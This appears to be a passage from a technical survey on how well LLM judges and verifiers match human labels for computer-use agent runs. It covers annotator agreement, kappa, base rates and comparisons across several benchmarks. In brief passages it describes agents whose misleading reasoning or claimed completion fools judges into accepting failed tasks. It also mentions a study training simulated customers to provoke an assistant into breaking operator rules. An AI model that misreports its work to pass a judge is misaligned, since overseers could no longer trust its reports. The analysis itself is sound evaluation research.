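Wang and colleagues initially had an experienced reviewer comment on each annotator's work. They found that reviewers could identify particular faults precisely but couldn't give comprehensive feedback on a run that took hours to label. They therefore required the reviewer to label the run independently first, and the software then highlighted where the two sets of labels differed. This roughly doubles the work, but it exposes missed errors and measures agreement across the whole dataset.

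### Balancing the set

Precision depends on the share of successes in a dataset, so precision figures from different datasets are not comparable, even for the same judge. The lenient judge from the earlier examples accepts 90% of successes and 30% of failures, and the last column below shows the precision it would have on each dataset.

| Dataset | Successes | Share | Precision of the same judge |
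|---|---|---|---|
| CUAVerifierBench, internal | 81 of 140 | 58% | 80% |
| CUARewardBench | 139 of 272 | 51% | 76% |
| OSReward | 440 of 1,019 | 43% | 70% |
| OSReward-Hard | 86 of 284 | 30% | 57% |
| AgentRewardBench | 356 of 1,302 | 27% | 53% |
| CUAVerifierBench, external | 17 of 106 | 16% | 36% |

The counts for CUAVerifierBench and OSReward-Hard are derived from published error rates, and those for the external part use the second-stage labels. The external part has only 17 successes, so a measured recall of 70% would have a standard error of about 11 percentage points.

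Balancing successes and failures doesn't remove every shortcut. Failed runs tend to be longer, so a judge could do fairly well by rejecting long ones. For the office tasks in AJ-Bench, Shi and colleagues chose some long successes and short failures. For the data-system tasks, they kept up to three successful and three failed runs of each task, from different models, and put them in the same format so that a judge couldn't infer the outcome from a model's style. These choices make the test fairer but less typical, since length does help predict failure in ordinary use.

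OSReward-Hard differs most from a typical sample. Sun and colleagues started with 373 candidates, mostly runs that annotators had disagreed on, and senior reviewers re-examined each one. They kept 284 and returned 89 to the main set, either because the disagreement didn't reflect real difficulty or to preserve the planned mix of platforms and outcomes. Many of the failed runs in the subset look like completed tasks.

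Choosing runs by human disagreement avoids tailoring the subset to one judge's weaknesses, but it also concentrates the runs whose labels are least certain. The second review corrected 18 labels, about 5% of the candidates, after the normal procedure had approved them. Any remaining errors will affect scores on the hard subset more than on the full set, so small differences between the best judges on the hard subset deserve little weight.

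## How consistent the human labels are

A judge loses a point whenever its verdict differs from the reference label, even if the label is wrong. Researchers usually can't count the wrong labels directly, so they have two people label the same runs and report how often their labels match. Low agreement means some labels are unreliable, but high agreement is weaker evidence that the labels are right, because both people can miss the same mistake.

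If annotators err independently, their agreement also determines the best score a judge can get. Suppose each annotator mislabels 6% of runs. Two of them agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens 0.94² + 0.06² = 89% of the time. A perfect judge scored against one annotator's labels would get 94%.

### Agreement in three datasets

Lù and colleagues report 89.3% agreement for AgentRewardBench, which is close to this example. The figure covers at most 100 of the dataset's 1,302 runs, and there is none for the office workflows, the live websites or the three agents other than GPT-4o.

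In the external part of CUAVerifierBench, 103 runs have two annotators. They agreed on the outcome in 79.6% of these runs before seeing the verifier's verdict (kappa 0.57) and in 82.5% afterwards (kappa 0.53). They agreed less about process (kappa 0.36 to 0.45). Rosset and colleagues conclude that judging how well an agent worked is more subjective than judging whether it reached the goal. The lowest process kappa, 0.36, comes from turning rubric scores into verdicts at the 0.8 threshold. Two annotators' scores for the same run differed by 0.21 on average, so they often fell on opposite sides of the threshold.

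In OSReward, the three annotators were unanimous on 75% of the runs. On the rest, one of the three pairs still agreed because the verdict was yes or no, so average pairwise agreement is 75% + 25%/3 = 83.3%. Sun and colleagues also report a "calibrated" Krippendorff's alpha of 0.797. Alpha is related to kappa but works for any number of annotators, and equals one minus the observed disagreement divided by the disagreement expected by chance. Observed disagreement here is 16.7%, and chance disagreement with two possible verdicts is at most about 50%, so ordinary alpha can't exceed about 1 − 16.7/50 = 0.67. The published value must therefore include some adjustment, but Sun and colleagues don't define it where they report the value.

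All the OSReward figures describe the labels before the senior reviewers' corrections, so the final labels are probably more reliable than one annotator's.

### Why a percentage and a kappa can't be compared

The percentages depend heavily on how many runs succeeded. In this invented example, two annotators label two sets of 100 runs and disagree on ten runs in each:

| | Half successes | Mostly failures |
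|---|---|---|
| Both say success | 45 | 5 |
| Both say failure | 45 | 85 |
| They disagree (evenly in both directions) | 10 | 10 |
| Raw agreement | 90% | 90% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 50% | 82% |
| Kappa | 0.80 | 0.44 |

In the second set, two annotators who labeled runs at random, each marking 90% as failures, would agree on 82% of runs. More worryingly, the actual annotators each marked ten runs as successes but agreed on only five.

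The agreement percentages for the three datasets can be compared only after the same correction for chance. Experts counted about 42% of GPT-4o's WebArena runs as successes, so 89.3% agreement corresponds to a kappa of about 0.78. For OSReward, ordinary alpha is about 0.66, given its share of successes.

| Dataset and label | Raw agreement | Corrected for chance |
|---|---|---|
| AgentRewardBench, success | 89.3% | about 0.78 (estimated) |
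| OSReward, success, first round | 83.3% | about 0.66 (estimated) |
| CUAVerifierBench, outcome, before seeing the verifier | 79.6% | 0.57 |
| CUAVerifierBench, outcome, after | 82.5% | 0.53 |
| CUAVerifierBench, process, before | 72.8% | 0.45 |
| CUAVerifierBench, process, after | 72.8% | 0.40 |
| CUAVerifierBench, process score of at least 0.8, before | 68.9% | 0.36 |

The order doesn't prove that AgentRewardBench has the best labels. Its tasks may be easier to judge, and its annotators were colleagues who may have shared assumptions about what counts as success.

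For CUAVerifierBench, percentage agreement on outcomes rose the second time annotators labeled the runs, but kappa fell. Rosset and colleagues describe the change as a slight improvement, which is true only of the percentage. Annotators called fewer runs successes the second time, which raised the agreement expected by chance from about 53% to 63%.

Percent agreement and kappa can lead to different conclusions. In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) had two groups of people and two language models review 104 runs that benchmarks had scored as failures. The human groups agreed with each other 85.6% of the time, and each human group agreed with each model only slightly less often, 76% to 82% of the time. But kappa was 0.59 between the human groups and only 0.19 to 0.32 between people and models. The sample deliberately included every run on which the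 models had disagreed, so these figures are lower than they would be on typical runs.

### Labels before and after seeing the verifier

After seeing the Universal Verifier's verdict and reasoning, the annotators of CUAVerifierBench changed 34 of their outcome verdicts (16.6%), 31 of them from success to failure. Kappa between the verifier and the annotators' majority label rose from 0.39 to 0.63.

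The published error rates imply these counts for the 106 runs:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| People and verifier both accept | 11 | 11 |
| People accept, verifier rejects | 18 | 6 |
| People reject, verifier accepts | 4 | 4 |
| Both reject | 73 | 85 |

The direction of the changes is less informative than it seems, because the verifier was much stricter than the annotators. Its judgments could have changed a majority label from success to failure in 18 cases, but from failure to success in only four.

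One explanation is that people had missed real failures. Some of the changes were clearly corrections, including the Porsche and neighbourhood-map runs described earlier. In another run, the user wanted weekly house cleaning. The annotator had given the agent credit for selecting a weekly filter on one platform, but the agent recommended a provider from a different source, where nothing confirmed that the provider offered weekly visits. Annotators also kept a success label on six of the runs the verifier rejected, so they didn't simply defer to it.

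The other explanation is that the verifier swayed them, since they read a detailed argument for one verdict before saying whether they agreed with it. *Bias in the Loop* (2025) studied people who reviewed labels suggested by an AI system. Those with favourable attitudes to AI left more of the system's mistakes uncorrected. Those with negative attitudes changed more labels, including some correct ones, but were more accurate overall. *Poli-Bias* (2026) used labels from annotators who had seen an earlier judge's assessment, and warns that such labels inflate agreement for judges that resemble the earlier one.

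The annotators may also have learned the verifier's standard. One reported becoming more cautious "about rewarding plausibility over verified completion". If annotators finished both stages of one run before starting the next, what they learned would have affected their later first-stage labels too, and the 0.39 would overstate how well the verifier agrees with people who have never seen it.

A randomised experiment could separate these explanations. After their first verdict, one group of annotators would see the verifier's real output, another would see a false output with the opposite verdict and an equally detailed argument, and a third would only look at the run again. If people had missed failures, the real output should change far more verdicts than the false one, and new experts who knew neither verdict should agree with the changes. If people were swayed, the false output would change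 many verdicts too. The third group would show how many verdicts change after a second look alone.

*Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) used a similar design with language models as judges, giving them true, flipped and placebo labels. The effect of a flipped label on the judges ranged from almost none to almost complete, depending on the model and the prompt. The examples show that some of the changes in CUAVerifierBench were corrections, but without such a test on people, the share is unknown.

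### Eight rejected successes

Rosset and colleagues rejected 8 of 30 success labels (27%) from AgentRewardBench. A single expert relabelled the 30 runs, which were a random sample of the labelled successes in which the agent had stopped by itself. Because the sample is small, the 95% interval is wide, from about 14% to 44%. Every run in the sample was labelled a success, so the exercise could find failures mislabelled as successes but not successes mislabelled as failures.

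Rosset and colleagues describe one of the eight. The task was to open the item whose picture is a desktop screenshot, but the agent opened a mattress listing whose picture is a phone screenshot. This looks like a plain labelling error, since the agent picked the wrong item under either team's rules.

The eight were probably not all slips of this kind. If AgentRewardBench's annotators made independent mistakes at the rate implied by their 89.3% agreement, only one or two of the 30 labels would be wrong. Rosset and colleagues' stricter rule on side effects probably explains about two more. The published recall figures imply that experts flagged possible side effects in about 6.5% of the test runs, which would be about two in 30 if side effects are equally common among successful runs.

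Roughly half of the eight remain. Some may come from Rosset and colleagues' rule that an answer without visible evidence fails. Others may be mistakes by the new expert, or mistakes that two annotators would both make, which agreement figures can't detect. The relabelling is therefore good evidence that the two teams apply different standards, but poor evidence that a quarter of AgentRewardBench's success labels are wrong.

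Either way, the disagreement limits scores. A judge that agreed with the new expert on every run would reject 27% of these runs labelled as successes, so its recall on them would be 73%.

### "As often as humans agree with each other"

Rosset and colleagues claim that their verifier agrees with humans as often as humans agree with each other. For outcomes, they compare the verifier's kappa of 0.58 with the annotators' 0.53 to 0.57. The appendix shows that the 0.58 uses the labels people gave after seeing the verifier's output. (It averages three runs of the verifier, which may be why it differs from the 0.63 above.)

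| Outcome labels | Verifier and majority label | Two annotators |
|---|---|---|
| Before seeing the verifier | 0.39 | 0.57 |
| After seeing the verifier | 0.58 to 0.63 | 0.53 |

The claim therefore holds for the second set of labels. For the first set, it holds in raw percentages but not in kappa. The verifier matched the majority label on 79% of runs, and the annotators matched each other on 79.6%. But a judge that rejected every run would have matched the majority label on 73%.

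The evidence on process is better because annotators gave their rubric scores before seeing the verifier's. The verifier's kappa with those scores is 0.43, within the human range of 0.36 to 0.45. However, the annotators used the verifier's rubric, which probably brought the scores closer together.

About a hundred runs are also too few to show that two levels of agreement are equal. The verifier's 0.39 has a 95% interval of roughly 0.16 to 0.62, and the annotators' 0.57 has one of roughly 0.41 to 0.73. These intervals overlap so much that the first-stage labels aren't firm evidence of a difference either.

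The two columns are also hard to compare because the verifier's kappa is against a majority label, while the annotators' is against another individual. A majority vote removes some individual mistakes, so it is easier to agree with. *A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan* (2026) measured this with four people and a model judge rating 168 images. The judge's weighted kappa was 0.53 to 0.58 against each person, close to the average of 0.53 between people. Against the majority of the four, it was 0.73, higher than for any pair of people.

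For the same reason, a judge can score higher than the rate at which two people agree. Three annotators who each independently mislabelled about 9% of runs would produce OSReward's pairwise agreement of 83.3%. Their majority vote would be wrong on 2.4% of runs, so a perfect judge would match it on 97.6%. In practice the majority is probably wrong more often, because annotators tend to mislabel the same runs. A fair comparison would leave out one annotator, then score both that annotator and the judge against the majority vote of the rest.

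Even a fair comparison would show only that the judge could replace one annotator without making the labels less consistent. That helps someone who would otherwise hire another annotator, but it doesn't show that either the judge or the annotators are right, because kappa is the same whichever side is wrong. In the first-stage labels, the verifier rejected 18 of the 29 runs that people accepted. This means the verifier missed 62% of the successes if the people were right, or that the people accepted 18 failed runs if the verifier was right.

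A better judge can agree with people less if they share a bias that it lacks. *AltRA-Test* (2026) proposes a statistical test of whether a model can stand in for human annotators. In a simulation where only the humans shared a bias, better models agreed with them less, and the share of better models that passed the test fell from 100% to about 90%. A judge that notices missing evidence would likewise agree less with annotators who tend to give credit for plausible-looking work.

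### Runs with more than one defensible verdict

Annotators sometimes disagree even though none of them has made a mistake. Rosset and colleagues give the example of a user who asks where NeurIPS 2025, an AI conference, is being held. The agent names the main venue but leaves out a second one in Mexico City. Whether that answer is a success depends on what the user needed to know, which the instruction doesn't specify.

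*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) separates three reasons why people give different ratings. They may interpret the task differently, lose attention, or consider several ratings reasonable and have to pick one. The usual "forced-choice" question, where people pick either success or failure, doesn't distinguish between these reasons. The alternative is to ask people for a response set, meaning every rating they consider reasonable.

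Leaving lapses aside, the share of people who choose "success" is

s + f × b

where s is the share who consider only success reasonable, b is the share who consider both verdicts reasonable, and f is the share of the second group who pick success when they have to choose. Suppose 40% of annotators choose success. It could be that 40% consider only success reasonable and 60% only failure, which is a real dispute. It could also be that everyone considers the run borderline and 40% of them happen to pick success. The majority label is "failure" in both cases, and a judge that says "success" is marked wrong. But in the second case, nobody considers its verdict unreasonable.

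This matters for choosing a judge because people and models may settle borderline cases differently. If people tend to fail such runs and a judge tends to pass them, the judge will get a lower agreement score even if it classifies clear successes and failures perfectly. Another judge may score higher just because it settles borderline cases as the annotators do. The final version, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, tested nine commercial models on 11 rating tasks. In the worst case, judges chosen by forced-choice agreement performed 31% worse than those chosen using response sets. The underlying model of annotation assumes that all annotators make lapses at the same rate, which is doubtful for long trajectories.

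For AgentRewardBench, CUAVerifierBench and OSReward, annotators had to choose an outcome label even when the outcome was unclear. Sun and colleagues screened out ambiguous instructions, which reduces this problem but leaves out requests that real users make. Lù and colleagues' annotators discussed unclear runs to reach a usable label, but that label can hide that a run was borderline.

Guerdan and colleagues suggest adding a "maybe" option to yes-or-no questions for cases where both answers are reasonable. Researchers could then compute a judge's error rates only on runs with one defensible verdict, and report separately how often it accepts borderline runs. A developer who filters training data might want a judge that rejects most borderline runs. Someone comparing agents would care more that the judge treats borderline runs the same way whichever agent produced them.

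## How judges score against human-labelled trajectories

Between April 2025 and July 2026, researchers tested judges on AgentRewardBench, CUARewardBench, CUAVerifierBench and OSReward. In the latest and largest test, the best judges matched the human outcome label on about 90% of all runs and about 70% of the hardest ones. Most judges accepted failed runs more often than they rejected successful ones. More capable models have appeared since, so the scores below apply only to the judges tested at the time.

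### The 70% ceiling of 2025

When Lù and colleagues released AgentRewardBench in April 2025, none of the model judges they tested exceeded 70% precision, so at least 30% of the runs each judge accepted were failures. Rosset and colleagues point out that these judges included one by Jiayi Pan and colleagues and one from NNetNav, a method for training browser agents.

The ceiling on precision sounds worse than it is, because only 27% of the runs in the dataset succeeded. A judge that accepted 85% of the successful runs and 14% of the failed ones would have a precision of about 70% on this dataset, but 86% on one with equal numbers of successes and failures.

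Lù and colleagues sorted the judges' mistakes into four kinds. A judge may overlook a mismatch between a page and the agent's description of it, accept the agent's misleading reasoning, miss a detail of the instruction, or misinterpret the purpose of an action. One example is the judge's acceptance of the unfinished cereal purchase.

### Outcome verdicts and step verdicts

*CUARewardBench* reports results from October 2025 for seven open models on 272 desktop runs, 139 of them successful. Three are general Qwen2.5-VL models of different sizes, and GLM-4.5V is a larger model with stronger visual reasoning. The two GUI-Owl models have extra training in operating computers. SE-WSM is a small reward model trained on 860 runs of 43 tasks in the Chrome browser.

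Six of the models judged each run with two prompts. The shorter one asks for a description of each screenshot and then a verdict. The longer one also asks the judge to look for redundant steps, the first error and the action that would have been correct.

| Model | Short prompt: accuracy | Successes accepted | Failures rejected | Long prompt: accuracy | Successes accepted | Failures rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
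| GLM-4.5V-106B | 82.0% | 92.8% | 70.7% | 80.1% | 77.0% | 83.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 71.0% | 75.5% | 66.2% | 76.5% | 74.1% | 78.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 72.8% | 80.6% | 65.2% | 75.4% | 69.1% | 82.0% |
| GUI-Owl-32B | 71.0% | 78.4% | 63.2% | 73.2% | 71.2% | 75.2% |
| GUI-Owl-7B | 68.4% | 71.9% | 65.6% | 69.9% | 76.8% | 63.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 62.1% | 74.8% | 49.2% | 59.6% | 50.4% | 69.2% |
| SE-WSM-7B | – | – | – | 54.8% | 20.1% | 91.0% |

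GLM-4.5V was the most accurate judge with either prompt, but its mix of errors differed. With the short prompt, it accepted 39 failures and rejected 10 successes. With the long prompt, it accepted 22 failures and rejected 32 successes. Total errors rose only from 49 to 54, which is well within sampling noise.

GLM-4.5V with the long prompt had the highest precision of any single judge here, at 82.9%. This doesn't show that judges had improved since April, because half of these runs are successes, a larger share than in AgentRewardBench. With the same error rates on AgentRewardBench's mix of runs, GLM-4.5V's precision would be about 63%, below the highest precision measured there.

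The models did much worse on single steps. GLM-4.5V classified 68% of the 346 labelled actions correctly with one prompt and 67% with another. The other models scored between 52% and 64%. Calling every action correct would have scored 53%. The low scores are partly because the annotators deliberately chose bad actions that look reasonable, so ordinary mistakes may be easier to catch.

GLM-4.5V judged individual steps with two prompts. With the first, it saw the run only up to the action being judged, and it accepted 89% of the good actions but also 55% of the bad ones. With the second, it saw the whole run and accepted 66% of the good actions and 32% of the bad ones. Youden's J was 0.34 both times, compared with 0.61 to 0.64 for the same model's outcome verdicts. Such a judge would therefore provide a much weaker signal for rewarding individual steps than its outcome scores suggest.

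### Three verifiers on the same web runs

Rosset and colleagues compared their Universal Verifier with two older judges on CUAVerifierBench in April 2026. The WebVoyager judge receives the screenshots and the agent's final answer, but not its actions. WebJudge extracts the key points of the task, selects the most relevant screenshots, and reads them with the full list of actions. It doesn't receive the final answer, because the agent may have made it up.

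The Universal Verifier takes more steps:

1. It writes a rubric from the task alone, before seeing the run.
2. It scores every screenshot for relevance to each criterion and examines the best few per criterion.
3. It grades the rubric from the agent's text, then again with the evidence from the screenshots. A difference between the two can expose a false claim.
4. It looks for side effects that the rubric did not anticipate.
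5. It gives a separate verdict on the outcome.

On a typical run with 47 screenshots, this took 65 calls to a model.

The outcome results below cover the 140 internal and 106 external runs. Rosset and colleagues tested the older judges with their original models and with GPT-5.2, which the Universal Verifier uses.

| Verifier | Internal: successes accepted | Failures rejected | Kappa | External: successes accepted | Failures rejected | Kappa |
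|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager, GPT-4o | 76% | 55% | 0.31 | 88% | 40% | 0.13 |
| WebVoyager, GPT-5.2 | 56% | 90% | 0.43 | 82% | 72% | 0.36 |
| WebJudge, o4-mini | 67% | 78% | 0.44 | 88% | 60% | 0.26 |
| WebJudge, GPT-5.2 | 43% | 93% | 0.33 | 71% | 74% | 0.31 |
| Universal Verifier, GPT-5.2 | 68% | 99% | 0.64 | 69% | 92% | 0.58 |

The Universal Verifier has the highest kappa on both parts, but it rejects almost a third of the successful runs. The external part is the fairer test because the internal runs were the verifier's development data.

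On the external part, the verifier's balanced accuracy is about 81%, against 77% for the WebVoyager judge with GPT-5.2. The gap in kappa is much wider because most external runs are failures, and accepting too many of them lowers kappa more than balanced accuracy.

The verifier's advantage on process labels nearly disappears outside its development data. Its kappa is 0.59 on the internal runs, where no competitor exceeds 0.34. On the external runs it is 0.43, while the WebVoyager judge with GPT-5.2 reaches 0.40, even though that judge outputs only whether the task succeeded.

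Even the external comparison is somewhat biased towards the Universal Verifier, because the annotators had seen its verdicts before giving these outcome labels. Rosset and colleagues don't report how the other two judges score against the labels the annotators gave before seeing the verdicts, so it isn't known whether the Universal Verifier would still lead on those.

### What 88% accuracy means for accepted runs

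The Universal Verifier's external result looks reassuring at first: an accuracy of 0.88, a false negative rate of 0.31 and a false positive rate of 0.08. These three numbers also determine the base rate. If b is the share of runs that succeeded, then

0.88 = 0.69 × b + 0.92 × (1 − b)

which gives b = 0.04 / 0.23, or about 17%. That would be about 18 of the 106 runs, but the published rates are rounded. The other judges' false negative rates of 0.12, 0.18 and 0.29 match 2, 3 and 5 misses out of 17, so the true count is almost certainly 17.

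The verifier therefore accepted about 12 of the 17 successes and 7 of the 89 failures. If someone used it to collect training examples from this agent on these tasks, a little over a third of the examples would be failures. The older judges would do worse, since between 64% and 78% of the runs they accepted were failures. The verifier's accuracy is also less impressive than it looks, because rejecting every run would have scored 84%.

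With so few successes, all of these estimates are rough:

| Measure | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Successes that the verifier rejects | 5 of 17 (29%) | 13% to 53% |
| Failures that it accepts | 7 of 89 (8%) | 4% to 15% |
| Accepted runs that are failures | 7 of 19 (37%) | 19% to 59% |

The intervals account only for uncertainty from sampling the runs, not for label errors or the annotators' exposure to the verifier. According to the labels assigned before that exposure, 4 of the 15 runs the verifier accepted were failures, so the conclusion about precision is similar.

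Only about 1% of accepted runs on the internal part were failures, compared with more than a third on the external set. The external figure is higher because a smaller share of its runs succeed and the verifier accepts more of the runs that fail, as a proportion. Either change alone would have raised the share of failures among accepted runs to only 7% or 8%.

### Twenty-seven judges on four platforms

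OSReward (July 2026) has the largest comparison. Sun and colleagues gave 27 models the same prompt and the same evidence from each run, without tools or access to the environment. The table shows some of these models, a baseline that rejects every run, and the smaller of the two reward models that Sun and colleagues trained.

| Judge | Full set: accuracy | Successes accepted | Failures rejected | Hard set: accuracy | Successes accepted | Failures rejected | Balanced accuracy |
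|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 89.7% | 91.1% | 88.9% | 69.7% | 69.8% | 69.7% | 69.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 89.5% | 91.8% | 87.8% | 67.3% | 66.3% | 67.7% | 67.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89.5% | 92.7% | 87.7% | 67.3% | 72.1% | 65.2% | 68.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 87.7% | 97.5% | 80.3% | 59.2% | 90.7% | 45.5% | 68.1% |
| GPT-5 | 87.4% | 86.8% | 87.9% | 58.1% | 43.0% | 64.6% | 53.8% |
| OS-Shepherd-9B | 86.1% | 86.6% | 86.0% | 60.2% | 66.3% | 57.6% | 61.9% |
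| Qwen3.5-397B | 85.8% | 95.2% | 78.6% | 58.5% | 91.9% | 43.9% | 67.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 83.9% | 73.0% | 92.2% | 63.0% | 30.2% | 77.3% | 53.8% |
| GPT-4o | 81.0% | 96.8% | 69.0% | 39.4% | 90.7% | 17.2% | 53.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 69.4% | 99.8% | 46.3% | 31.1% | 98.8% | 1.5% | 50.2% |
| Reject every run | 56.8% | 0% | 100% | 69.7% | 0% | 100% | 50.0% |

Claude Opus 4.8 had the highest accuracy on the full set, but the top three were too close to rank. Claude Opus 4.6 was slightly ahead on balanced accuracy (90.2% to 90.0%), and GPT-5.5 reached 90.4% accuracy when Sun and colleagues raised its reasoning effort.

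All 27 judges lost at least 20 points on the hard set, where their average accuracy was 52%. The runs themselves are harder to judge, and the larger share of failures explains almost none of the drop for the best judge, Claude Opus 4.8. With its full-set error rates, it would still have scored about 90% on the hard set's mix of successes and failures.

On the hard set, Opus 4.8 recognised 60 of the 86 successes and 138 of the 198 failures. It accepted the other 60 failures, so half of the runs it accepted had failed. Rejecting every run would have given the same accuracy but recognised none of the successes.

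Very different judges can also have similar accuracy. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5 scored 59.2% and 58.1% on the hard set, both well below the baseline. Sonnet accepted 91% of the successes and 54% of the failures, so its verdicts were still quite informative. GPT-5 accepted 43% of the successes and 35% of the failures, which is only slightly better than accepting runs at random. Sonnet is 14 points ahead on balanced accuracy.

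Five general models scored between 67% and 70% in balanced accuracy on the hard set, a difference within one standard error (about three points). One of the five is Qwen3.5-397B, an open model that is 11 points behind the leader in plain accuracy. Judges with similar balanced accuracy can still differ in how many failures they accept. Qwen3.5-397B accepted 56% of the hard failures and Opus 4.8 accepted 30%, so Opus would be much safer for filtering training data.

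Judging the full set once cost $86 with Opus 4.8, $45 with GPT-5.5 and $1.36 with OS-Shepherd-9B. Sun and colleagues estimate that a modest reinforcement learning run needs 51,200 verdicts, which would cost about $4,000 with Opus 4.8, $2,300 with GPT-5.5 and $68 with OS-Shepherd-9B. Developers may therefore use a cheaper judge in training than the one at the top of the table.

### Leniency towards failed runs

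In OSReward, 23 of the 27 judges accepted failed trajectories at a higher rate than they rejected successful ones on the full set. The median judge accepted 21% of the failed trajectories and rejected 4.5% of the successful ones. On the hard set, the medians were 56% and 16%.

Sun and colleagues also counted errors and found three wrongly accepted failures for every wrongly rejected success across all judges, and about two for the strongest judges. The dataset contains about 1.3 failures per success, so the counts would be somewhat unbalanced even if a judge's two error rates were equal. The error rates are therefore better evidence of leniency than the counts, and they also suggest that the judges are lenient.

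In about two-thirds of the errors, a judge accepted an incomplete task. One task required the agent to run `git status`. The command never appeared on the screen, but the agent's account suggested that it had done the work. In another, the agent entered a plausible spreadsheet formula and saved the file, but the formula returned zero for source data that plainly wasn't zero.

In Sun and colleagues' results, GPT-5.2 wrongly rejected about 119 successes and wrongly accepted about 45 failures. This contradicts their claim that every judge's main error is accepting failures. GPT-5, GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 also leaned towards rejection, though less strongly.

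GPT-5.2 was strict in Rosset and colleagues' tests too. On the internal runs of CUAVerifierBench, replacing o4-mini with GPT-5.2 in WebJudge cut the share of failures accepted from 22% to 7% but raised the share of successes rejected from 33% to 57%. Leniency is common among models but not universal, so a developer who switches models may also change whether the judge mostly accepts failures or mostly rejects successes.

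The same pattern appears with labels other than OSReward's. When Sun and colleagues ran eight judges on runs from OSWorld, 88% of the judges' errors were failed runs accepted as successful. The reference labels came from OSWorld's scripts, so some of these apparent errors may be correct verdicts on runs that a script wrongly marked as failed.

### Ratings of efficiency and alignment

Judges are much worse at rating how well an agent did a task than at telling whether it succeeded. For the successful runs in OSReward, Sun and colleagues asked each judge to rate the agent's efficiency and its alignment with what the user wanted. They scored the ratings by macro-recall, which is the share of correct ratings at each quality level, averaged over the levels, so that a judge couldn't score well by giving every run the most common rating. A judge that always gave the top rating for alignment would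 be right 87% of the time, but its macro-recall would be 50%.

| Judge | Alignment | Efficiency | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 58.7% | 68.2% | 63.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 52.9% | 68.7% | 60.8% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 47.6% | 71.4% | 59.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53.2% | 62.6% | 57.9% |
| Always the same rating | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% |

A score can fall below 50% because a judge that wrongly rejects a successful run gets no credit for its ratings of that run. Gemini 3.5 Flash accepted 95.7% of the successful runs. If it had given all of those the top alignment rating, it would have scored about 48%, almost exactly its actual score. So it probably detected hardly any of the 59 runs in which the agent did something minor that the user hadn't asked for.

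Sun and colleagues also measured how often a judge rates the better of two runs higher, counting ties as half. GPT-5.5 averaged 66.7% on this measure and Opus 4.8 65.6%, somewhat above their macro-recall. Even wrong ratings can carry some information about which run is better, so a developer could get more from using them to rank runs than from taking them at face value. But these judges still often tie two runs of different quality or put them in the wrong order.

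### A judge that flagged too much

Judges can also err heavily against the agent. *PROBE* (Mishra, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) trained models to play customers and provoke a flight-booking assistant into breaking its operator's rules. Programs checked most of the 20 rules, but a language model helped judge four that required some interpretation. Those four required the assistant to mention premium options when available, suggest a return flight when appropriate, get explicit confirmation before changing a booking, and keep internal pricing codes private.

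In October 2026, Mishra and colleagues reported how this judge compared with two human annotators. The annotators had labelled 208 instances and disagreed on only one. On the other 207, the judge found violations in 77% and the people in 20%:

| | People: violation | People: no violation |
|---|---|---|
| Judge: violation | 38 | 121 |
| Judge: no violation | 4 | 44 |

The judge caught 90% of the violations, but it also flagged 73% of the compliant instances. It agreed with the human labellers 39.6% of the time, with a kappa of 0.08. A judge that never reported a violation would have agreed with them 80% of the time. An earlier check had missed the problem because it measured only whether the judge repeated its own labels, which it did more than 90% of the time.

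Precision varied widely between rules. People agreed with 65% of the judge's flags about premium options, 18% of those about internal pricing and 12% of those about return flights. They agreed with none of its flags under the most serious of the four rules, which covers missing confirmation. That rule applies only when the assistant makes a change, such as a booking or cancellation, and this assistant rarely did. The judge seems to have flagged missing confirmations even when none was needed.

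The study covers four rules in one simulated environment, and both annotators are among its authors. The sample may also overrepresent the judge's mistakes, because the judge's verdicts were part of the reward for training the simulated customers. These limits make 73% a poor estimate of how often judges raise false alarms in general, but they don't account for the imbalance between 121 false alarms and 4 misses.

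The direction of a judge's errors therefore depends on what it has to decide, as well as on the model and prompt. Li's results on customer-service conversations also fit this, since GPT-6 Sol rejected many successful conversations for breaking a procedural rule. One explanation may be that judges search for faults when their prompt gives them rules to enforce. Another may be that they tend to find whatever the question asks about, reporting too many successes when asked about success and too many violations when asked about violations. Researchers could test the second explanation by asking a judge about the same runs twice, once whether the agent succeeded and once whether it failed.

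## Experiments on what changes a judge's verdict

Two judges on a leaderboard usually differ in several ways, including the model, the prompt and the evidence they receive. To find out which of these affects the verdict, researchers keep the labelled runs fixed and change one thing about the judge.

### Text and screenshots

Judges in OSReward normally receive the last five screenshots and the agent's reasoning and actions at every step. Sun and colleagues removed or changed parts of this evidence.

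| Change to the evidence | Average change in accuracy | Verdicts that flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Remove all reasoning and actions | −7.2 points | 22.7% |
| Remove the reasoning, keep the actions | −1.8 points | 11.6% |
| Show the last three screenshots, or the first and last two | less than 0.5 points | 5–7% |

Verdicts can change from right to wrong or from wrong to right, so a small change in accuracy can hide many changed verdicts. The figures imply that removing all the text changed about 15% of verdicts from right to wrong and about 8% from wrong to right. Removing only the reasoning changed about 7% from right to wrong and about 5% from wrong to right. The loss in accuracy from removing all the text was several times larger on web tasks, where the words an agent typed often don't appear in the last few screenshots.

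Lù and colleagues ran a similar test in 2025 with a judge built on GPT-4o mini, a small and now old model. They always gave the judge the agent's reasoning and actions, but varied how they presented the final page. The page structure in the table is an accessibility tree, a text outline of the page's elements.

| Final page shown as | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Screenshot | 64.5% | 78.3% |
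| Page structure | 61.5% | 86.1% |
| Both | 62.1% | 81.7% |
| Not shown | 60.7% | 73.9% |

Lù and colleagues conclude that extra information distracts the judge, because its precision was 2.4 points lower with both views than with the screenshot alone. This is weak evidence, since the difference is about one standard error for the roughly 360 runs the judge accepted. In response to the same prompt, the judge also had to say whether the agent got stuck in a loop. It caught 59% of looping runs when it couldn't see the final page but only 17% when it had both views, which is a clearer sign of distraction.

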